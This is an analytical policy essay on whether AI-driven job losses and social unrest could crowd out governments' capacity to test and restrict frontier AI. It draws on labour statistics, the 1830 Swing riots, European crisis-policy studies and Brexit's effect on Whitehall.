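# Social unrest and governments' capacity to oversee frontier AI

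## The argument that unrest would weaken AI oversight

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, including models that developers have built but not released. Since 2023 several governments have set up small public bodies to test these systems, and some have passed laws about them or made agreements with their developers. Some writers on AI policy fear that AI will disrupt jobs, incomes and politics so badly that governments will be unable to do this work. Others expect this disruption to strengthen oversight, since governments have often regulated an industry only after the public lost patience with it.

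An invented case illustrates the first group's argument. Between January and April, banks, insurers and law firms in a large democracy lay off 400,000 people and name AI as the reason. By March, people are marching in the capital every Saturday, and two of the marches end in fires. The finance ministry pays out more in benefits and collects less income tax, while parliament sits late on an emergency bill for displaced workers. In April, an AI developer tells the government that a model still in testing can guide an untrained person through most of the work of making a dangerous virus. The government now has to read the developer's report, rerun the tests, find out whether any law lets it hold the model back, and defend its decision to people who trust neither the company nor the ministry. But the minister in charge has spent the month on the riots, and the benefits office, whose software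 keeps failing, has borrowed two of the eight officials who could rerun the tests.

Barak (2026), a computer scientist with posts at OpenAI and Harvard, sketched a similar sequence for the United States in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* Job losses blamed on AI sour public opinion and slow the building of data centres. Then a terrorist group uses AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack, and the government panics and bars all new models from general release. From then on, the strongest systems run only inside the companies and for national security, where few outsiders can examine them. A rushed ban can therefore weaken oversight, just as neglect can.

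### Capacity, unrest and backlash

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it decides. It depends on attention, money, skilled staff, legal powers and the public's willingness to comply. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to score how well a country could withstand harm from advanced AI. It suggests measuring state capacity by tax revenue as a share of the economy, the government's control of its territory and the impartiality of public services. The paper acknowledges that its scores describe a single point in time, which limits their use here because the worry is that capacity would shrink while the shock is still going on. The measures also describe the state as a whole, so a country could score well on all of them and employ almost nobody who can test a frontier model.

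AI oversight is what governments do to test, monitor, restrict or stop frontier AI, through laws, agencies or agreements with developers. An oversight body is a public agency or institute that does this work, such as the UK AI Security Institute.

Unrest means mass protest, strikes, riots or political violence that public authorities must respond to. Backlash is public hostility to AI or its makers, which may appear only in opinion polls. McGuire's *The Coming AI Backlash* reported that 26 percent of American voters had positive feelings about AI and 46 percent negative ones, and that state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI-related bills in 2025. These are examples of backlash, and none required a public-order response. In Britain, LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast* (2026) describes hostility from opponents of data centres, artists angry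 about copyright and parents worried about children. It also mentions two attacks in April 2026 on Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Those attacks were violent, but investigators and bodyguards can deal with two attacks on one man without taking up a cabinet's time.

The distinction matters because backlash threatens a government with lost votes, which may even push it to regulate, while unrest uses up police time, emergency money and ministers' time, whatever the government thinks of the protesters' cause.

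### What oversight needs from a state

AI oversight draws on the rest of government in at least six ways. The United States offers a recent example of each.

- Legislators have to give it time, and then agree. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, called consensus on federal AI regulation almost unimaginable that year, with one camp wanting to let the industry rip and the other wanting to brake.
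- It needs a budget. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the main US oversight body for frontier AI. According to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, it has neither authorisation in statute nor appropriate funding.
- It needs technical staff, who are scarce. Early in 2025 a memo to federal agencies about employees still on probation could have finished off CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, because nearly everyone there was a recent hire. As Ball recounts in *On the US AI Safety Institute*, the administration then clarified that it was not ordering dismissals.
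- It needs legal powers. For 18 days in June 2026 two of the most capable American models went dark worldwide because of the US government. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, took the episode as a reason to build something less blunt.
- Overseers need access to developers. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that technical expertise sits in a handful of companies, whose commitments to share information with the government are voluntary (CNAS (2025) wants the state to build more capacity of its own). *Radical Optionality*, a set of policy proposals, would add reporting rules, powers to gather information and protection for whistleblowers.
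- It needs public trust, or at least legitimacy, which is the public's acceptance that an authority has the right to decide even when people dislike the decision. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, blamed sensational warnings about AI for a backlash that left the subject polarised and gridlocked. Amodei runs Anthropic, a developer that regulation would bind, so this is an interested witness.

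Mass unrest caused none of these problems. They show that governments already have little capacity for oversight, which is some reason to think that a shock could do a lot of damage, but they are not evidence that it would.

### The six premises

In the premises below, "turmoil" covers unrest together with the job losses and political upheaval around it.

1. Fast AI progress causes serious turmoil.
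2. Turmoil takes attention, money and staff away from matters outside the emergency. (Political scientists call this crowding out.)
3. Turmoil turns voters, and the governments they elect, against expert agencies.
4. Turmoil makes governments rely on AI in order to cope.
5. AI oversight is among the things that lose.
6. The loss raises the danger from frontier AI.

Premises 2, 3 and 4 are separate routes to premise 5, so the argument survives the failure of any two of them. If, for illustration, each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all six hold would be 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent. The chance that premises 1, 5 and 6 hold along with at least one of the three routes would be 0.8³ × (1 − 0.2³), or about 51 percent. In reality the routes are probably linked, since a government that has run out of money tends to lose the public's patience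 too. That would raise the first figure and lower the second.

Different conclusions therefore need different premises:

| Conclusion | Premises needed |
|---|---|
| AI-driven turmoil endangers oversight through resources, trust and reliance on AI all at once, so no single safeguard is enough | All six |
| AI-driven turmoil makes frontier AI more dangerous by weakening oversight | 1, 5, 6 and any one of 2, 3 and 4 |
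| A severe crisis of any origin weakens AI oversight | 5 and any one of 2, 3 and 4 |
| Governments should protect the budgets of oversight bodies before a crisis comes | 2, 5 and 6 |
| A government in turmoil will lean on AI systems that it has not had time to check | 4 |

Someone who thinks AI will disrupt the labour market only slowly can reject premise 1 and still accept the third and fourth conclusions, because a war or a banking collapse would have the same effect. The last conclusion concerns a danger that does not depend on oversight bodies being weakened. A welfare office that lets an unreliable model make its decisions is a problem even if the national testing institute keeps all its staff.

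Premise 5 is the most open to attack. Unrest can distract a government from unrelated policy, but here the crisis would be about AI, and that could bring AI oversight more attention than it has ever had. McGuire expects public anger to make the current near-absence of federal AI regulation in the United States unsustainable, and some advocates hope to use unrest over automation to win an international ban on frontier AI research. The reply is that this attention may go to the wrong AI issues. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, pointed out that job losses fit easily into mainstream politics, while loss of control (AI systems acting in ways that people cannot stop or correct) has high stakes but no familiar precedent. A parliament could spend a year debating AI without addressing the testing of unreleased models. McGuire also thinks that the longer serious policymaking waits, the more likely the eventual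 response is to be a hasty reaction to a crisis.

Government cuts can reduce oversight even of very dangerous things. In October 2026, Newhouse reported in *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* that the Government Accountability Office, the auditor that works for Congress, had found that staff reductions led to less oversight of the security of nuclear material. The case is relevant to AI because general workforce cuts reached a specialised safety function that few people would have chosen to weaken. However, the cuts came from a policy of shrinking the civil service, not from unrest. The case is a little more worrying for AI because nuclear oversight has decades of law and habit behind it, and AI overseers have much less to fall back on.

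Premise 6 assumes that a government would have used the capacity it lost. One reader of *The AI Adoption Gap*, an essay about how the US government should adopt AI, objected on the Effective Altruism Forum that the obstacle to good AI regulation is a lack of willingness rather than a lack of competence. If so, an agency that has lost its capacity and a well-funded one without political backing would produce much the same result. The premise also depends on what developers do voluntarily. McGuire notes that leading American companies were already withholding their most advanced models for fear of misuse, though nothing required them to. Losing government oversight matters less while that restraint lasts, and matters most if competition weakens it.

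### Who has made the argument

*The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* (Leicht, March 2025) comes closest to stating the full argument. Leicht worries about the interval between AI that does human-level work at scale and AI that far exceeds people. In that interval, job losses could produce a "Luddite political environment", unequal access to AI could set countries against one another, and slow institutions could fall behind. Governments would then, in Leicht's view, have to make policy on superintelligence in the worst possible conditions. Leicht argues against relying on an alarming event to prompt politicians to act, because there will be alarms on every subject at once and officials will struggle to tell which ones matter. The essay covers premises 1, 5 and 6 and part of premise 2. It openly assumes that the interval will be long enough for politics to react. If AI went from human-level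 to far beyond it in a few weeks, the turmoil would not have time to build up.

Samuel Hammond had made this point earlier, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023). Even if the intermediate stages of AI kill nobody, Hammond wrote, they may raise the risk of a final catastrophe "by upending the very institutions we'll need". The essay describes a scenario that runs to 2045. Congress panics and produces proposals that go nowhere, and regulators cannot keep track of an economy that moves at machine speed. Tax revenue falls as income shifts from labour to capital, and private firms take over one public function after another. At the end, a company is about to switch on a superintelligent system and no authority is left to stop it. Protesters barely figure in the scenario, and the state fails mainly because it is slow. Rules for frontier models exist but collapse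 because powerful computers become commonplace. Hammond made the general claim more strongly in *Ninety-five theses on AI*, writing that even in the best case, an intelligence explosion (a rapid run of AI systems improving AI) is likely to bring state collapse or a change of regime.

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) also describes how agencies can be overloaded without unrest. A million polite, well-argued, AI-written submissions can swamp an agency that has to read them, even though none breaks a rule. The paper gives one of the plainest statements of premises 5 and 6: if the institutions that govern AI are weakened, society loses its ability to coordinate against catastrophic risks.

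Premise 1 has the most precedent in published work. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, examined an unlikely but disastrous outcome in which AI concentrates the economy, breaks democratic institutions and tears the social fabric. But he presents this as a danger that the fixation on controlling AI has obscured, whereas the argument here links the two concerns. Anthropic also linked them in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), writing that disruption to employment and to the balance of power could make it harder to build AI carefully, and that the two kinds of risk would compound. Its point was about developers, however, and did not extend to governments.

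The support for premise 3 is mostly suggestive. Dafoe (2022) argued that institutions find it especially hard to adapt when an issue touches deep social conflicts, and *AI populism's warning shots* (2026) predicts that most people who fight over AI policy from now on will care about it only because it bears on beliefs they already hold. Neither claims that voters would turn against a testing agency.

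Premise 4 has a clearer source in Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap*, which warns that a government that falls behind on AI may rush to adopt it once a crisis arrives. A small version of this has already appeared without any unrest. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, Will (2026) reported that an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture thought human checks on AI had become unworkable because the department had lost resources.

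A more general literature on how lesser harms add up is relevant to premise 6. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes the familiar picture of one abrupt catastrophe from an "accumulative" one, in which smaller, connected disruptions gradually cross critical thresholds. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) traces causal paths from AI to existential risk that don't depend on hypothetical future capabilities. Weakened oversight would fit either account, though both are much broader than the argument here.

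Few people have made the whole argument, and the three writers who come closest pass quickly over the same step. Leicht describes a state that is distracted and badly informed, Hammond one that is obsolete, and Barak one that panics. None of them traces how a wave of layoffs or a month of riots would affect the funding and staff of a particular oversight body.

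## Whether AI is causing unrest, and how fast it could grow

By the end of 2026, AI had not caused mass layoffs in the United States, where most of the evidence comes from. It had probably made some office jobs harder for young people to get, though. Premise 1, that fast AI progress causes serious turmoil, is therefore still mostly a forecast. Its plausibility depends on how quickly machines take people's work and how people react.

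### Jobs at the end of 2026

US unemployment fell to 4.0 percent in November 2026, even though payrolls shrank by 6,000 when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000 (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). Unemployment fell because people left the labour force, which had lost a million members in a year. With fewer workers, the economy also needs fewer new jobs to keep unemployment steady, and economists now put that number close to zero (Lichtenberg, *‘Welcome to the new zero’*, 2026). Hourly wages had risen 3 percent in a year while prices had risen 3.7 percent, which is a reason for discontent whether or not AI contributed to it.

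Employers have attributed only a small share of layoffs to AI. Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 such layoffs from May 2023 to October 2026, according to Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off some 1.6 million people in an ordinary month. The count excludes hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. It also relies on the reasons companies give, and a company may prefer blaming AI to admitting weak sales. Andy Challenger, whose outplacement firm keeps a similar tally, suggested that some companies cut jobs to pay for AI, whether or not AI then does the work. The firm recorded 38,579 cuts attributed to AI in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October. That drop is too large to be explained by a change in AI's usefulness, so the tally probably reflects what companies like to announce as much as AI's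 effect on jobs.

Goldman's model estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries as of June. Meanwhile, construction employment linked to data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend, though those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

The clearer signs are in hiring. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by two research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, that found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than growth from 2005 to 2019 would have predicted. The shortfall came mostly from people not being hired. But the estimate depends on the assumption that the earlier trend would have continued, and the researchers named two possible causes other than AI, higher interest rates and the end of a hiring binge during the pandemic.

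*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) came closer to isolating AI's effect on employment. It used payroll records covering millions of US workers up to June 2026 to compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the more exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no widespread displacement across the economy. A slump confined to software and similar industries could explain part of the gap among young workers, but a general slump in youth hiring could not, because it would have affected both groups. According to a review by SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in Britain, which also began in 2022.

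A hiring freeze seems less likely than a wave of layoffs to lead to protests. Workers laid off together know one another, have the same employer to blame and know the date it happened. Graduates whose applications go unanswered lack all three, and most cannot know whether AI was the reason.

### Protest, violence and polls

So far people have directed their anger at AI companies and their buildings. A 20-year-old firebombed the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the target of two attacks in April 2026. Wilkins mentions that attack in *If AI Causes a Mass Unemployment Crisis*, along with widespread loathing of data centres and workers who admit to sabotaging their employers' AI. Most opposition to data centres has gone through ordinary politics. McGuire notes that some state bills in 2025 proposed moratoriums on building them, and that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez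 have called for a national one. Strikes over AI have been orderly too. American video-game performers struck from July 2024 to June 2025, largely over AI copies of their voices and movements, and settled the dispute by contract.

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a political scientist at the Royal Military College of Canada whom Wilkins quotes, thinks AI is creating conditions that have historically preceded political violence. He points to corporate surveillance, public money for the industry, and data centres that small towns never agreed to. He also expects attackers to change targets as the obvious ones become harder to reach. In his view, the risk moves to researchers on open campuses when executives hire bodyguards, and then to the electricity substations that supply those campuses when they put up fences. Local politicians who approved a data centre likewise become targets in place of national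 figures whom attackers can't get near. Staff of oversight bodies might also become targets, since they are public officials who work with AI companies, though Veilleux-Lepage does not mention them.

Polls show widespread dislike of AI. McGuire cites a finding that only 10 percent of Americans are more excited than concerned about it, and Wilkins cites a survey in which seven in ten thought it would make finding work harder. But AI was not on the Gallup list of voters' most important issues that McGuire consulted, and people can dislike something for years without doing much about it. The polls may also reflect wider grievances. Tran's *The Age of AI Anxiety* (2025) describes the mood as a mixture of economic insecurity, unease about systems that nobody can explain, and disillusionment with politics.

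All of this is protest against AI. The argument about state capacity depends more on general disorder that AI causes through the economy, such as riots over rent, benefits or unemployment by people who may have no opinion about AI. Nobody has clearly observed such disorder yet, and the employment figures make it unlikely that it has happened on a significant scale. It would also be hard to recognise, because neither the protesters nor the government would know which protesters had lost their jobs to AI.

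### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

There is good evidence that machines can cause this kind of disorder, but it is almost two centuries old. Farm workers in Kent began to riot in August 1830, and more than 3,000 incidents followed across 45 counties over the next two years. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone, but they also set fires, looted and assaulted officials. They signed threatening letters with the name of an imaginary leader, Captain Swing.

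Threshing, which separates grain from husks, provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income when done by hand. A horse-powered machine let one worker do the work of five. Historians had long blamed the riots on the machines, but also on a poor harvest, the loss of common land, an overstretched system of poor relief and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tried to isolate the effect of the machines.

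Researchers searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830 for advertisements that mentioned threshing machines and added machines listed in official surveys of farming. They then matched the results to records of riots in 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6 percent in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 percent where machines had spread.

That comparison could mislead, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the effect, or some other feature of a parish may have attracted both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore looked for something that affected where machines were used but had no other connection with rioting, and chose soil. Early threshing machines paid for themselves only on wheat, which was hard to grow on Britain's heavy clay. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many machines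 as parishes with no heavy soil. The two kinds of parish had similar levels of unrest before 1830 and spent similar amounts on poor relief, but in 1830 there were far more riots in the wheat-growing parishes on lighter soil. Using only the differences in machine use that soil explains, Caprettini and Voth estimated that each extra machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 more riots.

That estimate is very large compared with the average of 0.3 riots per parish, partly because most machines were never advertised in newspapers. Rioters are known to have attacked threshers in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes, or 11 percent, had ever advertised one. Each advertised machine therefore represents several real ones. If the same 11 percent applied everywhere, one real machine would account for about 0.7 riots, still more than twice the parish average. This correction is rough, but its result is more believable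 than the headline figure. The soil method accounts for lasting differences between parishes, but it is less able to rule out a shock specific to 1830 that hurt wheat growers most, such as a bad wheat harvest.

The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing town as in the rest, apparently because labourers there could leave for other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons on which labourers used to keep animals. These comparisons don't use the soil method, and Caprettini and Voth call them suggestive. In an LSE blog post, they concluded that governments should consider welfare and alternative jobs, and not try to slow technology down.

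The case supports premise 1 in one respect: losing work to machines can cause general disorder, including violence against people who had nothing to do with the machines. It was also disorder on a scale that occupied the state, which sent in the army and set up a special commission that passed 252 death sentences. (The riots' effect on political reform belongs with the case for unrest, later on.)

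In other respects, AI is a poor match for the threshing machine. Threshing was the main winter work of the largest group of workers in most English counties, and the people who lost it lived close together and had neither a vote nor unemployment insurance. The young people now missing out on office jobs are scattered and can vote, and many have families or other jobs to fall back on. Caprettini and Voth point out that unrest caused by technological unemployment has been rare. They thought recent technologies were less disruptive partly because these affected few workers at a time and created skilled jobs as they destroyed others, but neither would be true of AI that could do most office work.

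### Two views of how fast disruption will come

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in November, predicts that AI will probably become good enough in 2027 that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers. It gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The forecasters' main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. METR added that it would not be surprised if progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

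The AI Futures Project's forecasts change a lot. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's expected date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported only a slight further change. Less than three months later, they inferred a speed-up that even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance. An error this large is a reason to treat the new dates with caution. But it does not support the view that the group expects progress too soon, because all three of its 2026 revisions were towards earlier dates.

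Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI's economic effects to take decades. In their essay on AI as "normal technology", published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products, and adopting those products. Adoption is slow because people and organisations have to change how they work. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station to show up in productivity statistics, because factories gained little until their owners redesigned them around it. By August 2024, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold no matter how fast AI methods improved.

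Both forecasts could come true, because one is about what AI will be able to do and the other is about what firms will do with it. The underlying disagreement is about whether people would still need to reorganise their work around very capable AI. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, an AI that can do all white-collar work could do much of the reorganising itself, because most of that is white-collar work. However, it still could not make a regulator approve it or a manager dismiss a loyal team.

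The figures so far fit the slower view better. Lichtenberg reported that 25.0 percent of US workplaces used AI in late 2026, up 0.4 percentage points from the previous reading, although firms had adopted it slightly faster than they had predicted six months earlier. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Eighteen months later unemployment was 4.0 percent. The rise he described could still happen by 2030, but there is little sign of it yet.

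Slow adoption may still end in sudden job losses. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the bank's finding that companies have tended to save automation layoffs for downturns. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman forecasts no recession in 2027 and expects larger job losses from AI only in later years. The Swing riots followed a similar pattern. Farmers adopted the threshing machine, first built in 1786, in large numbers after 1810, but the countryside stayed fairly quiet until a bad year in 1830.

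### Why speed matters more than the total

Losing a given number of jobs over eighteen months is a very different problem for a government from losing them over ten years. *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey study (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimated that about 11 million US workers may have to leave declining occupations within a decade. The table spreads those 11 million over shorter periods and compares them with the current 1.6 million layoffs a month. This comparison overstates the damage somewhat, since some of these workers would retire or find a new job before being laid off.

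| Period | Workers per month | Compared with current layoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 92,000 | 6 percent |
| 3 years | 306,000 | 19 percent |
| 18 months | 611,000 | 38 percent |

The existing system of benefits and job centres could probably cope with job losses spread over ten years. If the same losses came over eighteen months, it would have more than a third more claimants every month, and few of them could move quickly into other work. Ramírez and colleagues found that only about one in seven could change occupation with little or no retraining, and that roughly 85 percent of growing jobs require a credential or certificate. Retraining, for example as a nurse, would take just as long however quickly the old jobs disappeared.

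US agencies begin work on a budget more than a year before they can spend it. If AI that can do all office work arrived before 2028, it would come after the midterm elections of November 2026, and Americans would have no national vote in which to respond until the presidential election of November 2028. Officials would have to manage with the laws, staff and money they already had, and protest would be voters' main way of being heard in the meantime.

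Faster change does not always cause more unrest, because turmoil takes time to build, as Leicht's argument assumes. Premise 1 is most plausible for changes that take one to five years, or for slower changes that a recession suddenly turns into a crisis.

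## How crises push other issues off the government's agenda

The evidence for premise 2, that turmoil crowds out other matters, comes mostly from recessions and Brexit. It supports a narrower version, in which crises seem to hold up new laws and big decisions more than they disrupt routine work.

### Why leaders deal with only a few issues at a time

*The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) argues that governments rarely lack information. Agencies, lobbyists, academics and think tanks send American policymakers more than they can read, so the hard part is choosing which problems to work on.

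Governments handle many issues at once by dividing the work. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) describes thousands of issues being handled in parallel, each by a small community of officials, legislators, interest groups and experts. The people who regulate pesticides don't have to wait for the people who run pensions. But presidents and legislatures take up major issues one at a time, or a few at most.

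Specialists can adjust a policy, but they seldom overhaul it, because many of them benefit from the existing arrangement and few outsiders are watching. A major change usually needs the attention of political leaders, who can pass a law or rewrite a budget, though many reforms fail even after getting that attention.

Most policies therefore stay much the same for years and then change abruptly. Jones and Baumgartner call this pattern "punctuated equilibrium", a term borrowed from palaeontology. Problems also build up while leaders attend to other issues, which is one reason the eventual correction tends to be large.

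In the 1960s, riots in many American cities drew attention to crime, the issue closest to the unrest. The federal government had played a modest part in crime policy until then. Press coverage of crime, public concern and congressional hearings rose together, and Congress passed a major crime act in 1968. Federal spending on crime and justice then doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972.

When a crisis takes up the government's attention, other issues get less of it. Jones and Baumgartner point out that a warning strong enough to prompt action in a quiet year may prompt none when the agenda is crowded. They also think that emotion largely decides what gets attention, and that people find it very hard to compare one danger with another. More Americans died on the roads in the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001 than in the attacks themselves, yet most people would be horrified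 by a proposal to move money from homeland security to road safety. A minister who had to weigh a technical memo about a dangerous AI model against a burning street would face a similar comparison.

If the theory is right, crowding out would affect some parts of AI oversight much more than others. A body that already has staff, money and access to models can keep testing them without the prime minister's help, but it needs the prime minister, or someone nearly as senior, to get new legal powers or to stop a large company from releasing a product. Oversight would suffer most where governments have not finished building it, as in the United States, where CAISI still has no basis in statute.

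### What 45 crisis years did to policy in Europe

Political scientists call an issue crisis-proximate if its supporters can easily present it as part of solving the current crisis, and crisis-remote if that is hard to do. In a recession, unemployment benefits are crisis-proximate and the law on euthanasia is crisis-remote. If leaders have limited attention, a recession should slow change most on crisis-remote issues.

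Fernández-i-Marín, Hurka and colleagues (2019), in *Systemic Dynamics of Policy Change*, tested this on 13 Western European countries from 1980 to 2013. They compared social policy, environmental policy and what they call morality policy, which covers abortion, euthanasia, prostitution and pornography. They counted a crisis whenever a country's economy shrank over a full year, and found 45, mostly in the early 1980s, early 1990s and late 2000s.

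To measure policy, they drew up a grid for each area, with a row for each thing a government might regulate and a column for each tool it might use. If the only environmental problems were carbon monoxide from cars and from factories, and the only tools were a tax and a legal limit, the grid would have four boxes. A government that limited both sources but taxed neither would fill two boxes and score 50 percent. The real environmental grid had 624 boxes. France's score for social policy rose from about 12 percent in 1980 to 16.5 percent in 2005.

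The researchers then measured the variance of each score's yearly changes, which is how widely those changes spread around their average. Variance is high if a country adds many rules one year, none the next and repeals several in the third, and low if it adds a single rule every year. Low variance therefore means small, predictable changes. Variance fell in all three areas after a crisis year, most of all in morality policy.

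| Policy area | Link to an economic crisis | Fall in variance | Rare large changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social | Close | 58 percent | Much more extreme |
| Environmental | Fairly close | 67 percent | More extreme |
| Morality | Remote | 83 percent | No clear difference |

Variance uses squared distances, so these figures make the effect on the typical yearly change look larger than it was. An 83 percent fall in variance means the typical yearly change shrank by about 59 percent.

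The last column of the table concerns the "tails" of the distribution, the far ends where the rarest and largest values lie. Daily changes in share prices, for example, have long tails because most are small but a few are crashes. Fernández-i-Marín and colleagues estimated the length of the tails separately from the variance and found that crises lengthened them for social policy and, less strongly, for environmental policy. In these two areas, governments made fewer large changes during a crisis, but those changes were more drastic than the large changes made in better times. One example is Germany's Hartz IV reforms of unemployment benefits, which Chancellor Gerhard Schröder managed to present as essential to economic recovery, an argument nobody could have made for a reform of abortion law.

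There is another possible explanation, which is that governments in a recession change less because they have run out of money. The researchers allowed for each country's public debt. They also looked separately at Denmark, Sweden and Switzerland during years when strict budget rules bound their governments. Tight budgets made the pattern stronger in social and environmental policy, but the general effect of crises remained. This check is fairly weak, because those three countries had few recession years while the rules applied. The result for morality policy is more persuasive. It costs a government almost nothing to rewrite the law on euthanasia, yet this was the area where change slowed most. (Budget cuts can still damage regulators in their own right, as some did after 2008.)

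The study has two other weaknesses. Only one of its three areas, moral questions, is far removed from the economy, and the other two barely differed, so something peculiar to moral questions might explain the gap. The grid records only whether a rule exists, so the score would stay the same if a government dismissed half of its environmental inspectors.

Like morality policy, testing unreleased AI models costs little by government standards and would not bring back anyone's job. In an unemployment crisis, officials would have trouble presenting it as part of the solution unless politicians came to see the crisis itself as a problem with AI. But delay would do more harm in AI policy than in abortion law. If a parliament puts off abortion reform for two years, the old law stays in force, whereas frontier AI often has no existing law and the models change within months.

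### Brexit and the British government

Brexit is a well-documented case of a single issue dominating a government's agenda. After the referendum of June 2016, officials had to disentangle thousands of British rules from EU law and prepare for several possible outcomes, including departure without a deal. Meanwhile, Parliament and the cabinet were divided over which outcome they wanted.

The Institute for Government's *Whitehall Monitor 2019* found that a third of Treasury staff were working on Brexit. Even Brexit legislation was moving slowly, with only five of the 13 bills that the government said it needed before leaving the EU through Parliament. Fewer than a fifth of the government's major projects looked likely to succeed, compared with almost half in 2013. In late 2018, the head of the civil service told a parliamentary committee that some departments had "paused some of their other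 domestic policy agenda", the New Statesman reported.

Governments can also add capacity in a crisis. The civil service grew about 5 percent, from 384,260 people in June 2016 to 404,160 in September 2018, which reversed a fifth of the job cuts made since 2010. But the larger workforce was not necessarily more experienced, because some departments, including the Treasury, lost two in five of their staff in a single year to other departments or to jobs outside the civil service. An AI oversight body would have even more difficulty replacing its staff, because AI companies want to hire the same people.

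#### Did other policies really suffer?

The LSE GV314 Group, made up of staff and students at the London School of Economics, surveyed 268 public affairs professionals in February 2020 for *Brexit, interest groups and changes to the ‘logic of negotiation’*. These professionals represent charities, trade associations or companies to the government. The group asked them whether Brexit had pushed other important issues lower on the government's agenda than they deserved. Of those who replied, 86 percent said that it had and 4 percent said that nothing important had been neglected.

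Among the 86 percent, a total of 92 percent said major policy decisions had suffered, and 73 percent said the details of policy had. This fits the theory's prediction that matters needing a leader's attention will suffer most, though the details suffered too. The neglect also extended well beyond the departments busiest with Brexit. People who dealt mainly with the health, welfare and education departments reported it at least as often as those who dealt with the Treasury and the trade department.

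One reason may be that departments draw on the same limited staff. One respondent to the survey said ordinary regulations had stalled because Brexit was taking up so much of government lawyers' time. More than half of respondents agreed that the best civil servants had left other work to deal with Brexit. An emergency over jobs could similarly hold up AI rules, without any minister deciding to drop them, because the lawyers who would draft them were busy with a benefits bill.

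The survey is weaker evidence than its percentages suggest, because only 18 percent of the people contacted replied, and lobbyists are likely to think their own issues deserve more attention in any year. One respondent also found that officials working on housing and planning benefited, because they could make small technical improvements without interference while leading politicians were distracted. A little-known testing institute might benefit in the same way for a while, as long as it needed nothing from those politicians.

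Counts of legislation are less subjective but harder to interpret. In Britain, Acts of Parliament set out the main rules and ministers fill in the details through statutory instruments, which outnumber Acts by more than 30 to one. Bevan and Greene (2025), in *Administrating crisis is just a transition*, sorted these instruments by subject from 1987 to 2022, excluding temporary ones such as traffic restrictions for roadworks. The total usually dipped when a new government took office and then recovered. After the 2015 election it did not recover, and in 2016 it fell to just over 750, the lowest in the period.

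Brexit can't be the whole explanation, because the referendum came halfway through 2016. Conservative-led governments had also promised to remove two old regulations, and later three, for every new one, and the civil service had been shrinking for years. Bevan and Greene's statistical model controls for the changes of government in 1997, 2010 and 2015 and for the departure from the EU in 2020, but it has no term for the referendum, so it can't distinguish the effect of preparing for Brexit from the effect of having a government that wanted fewer rules.

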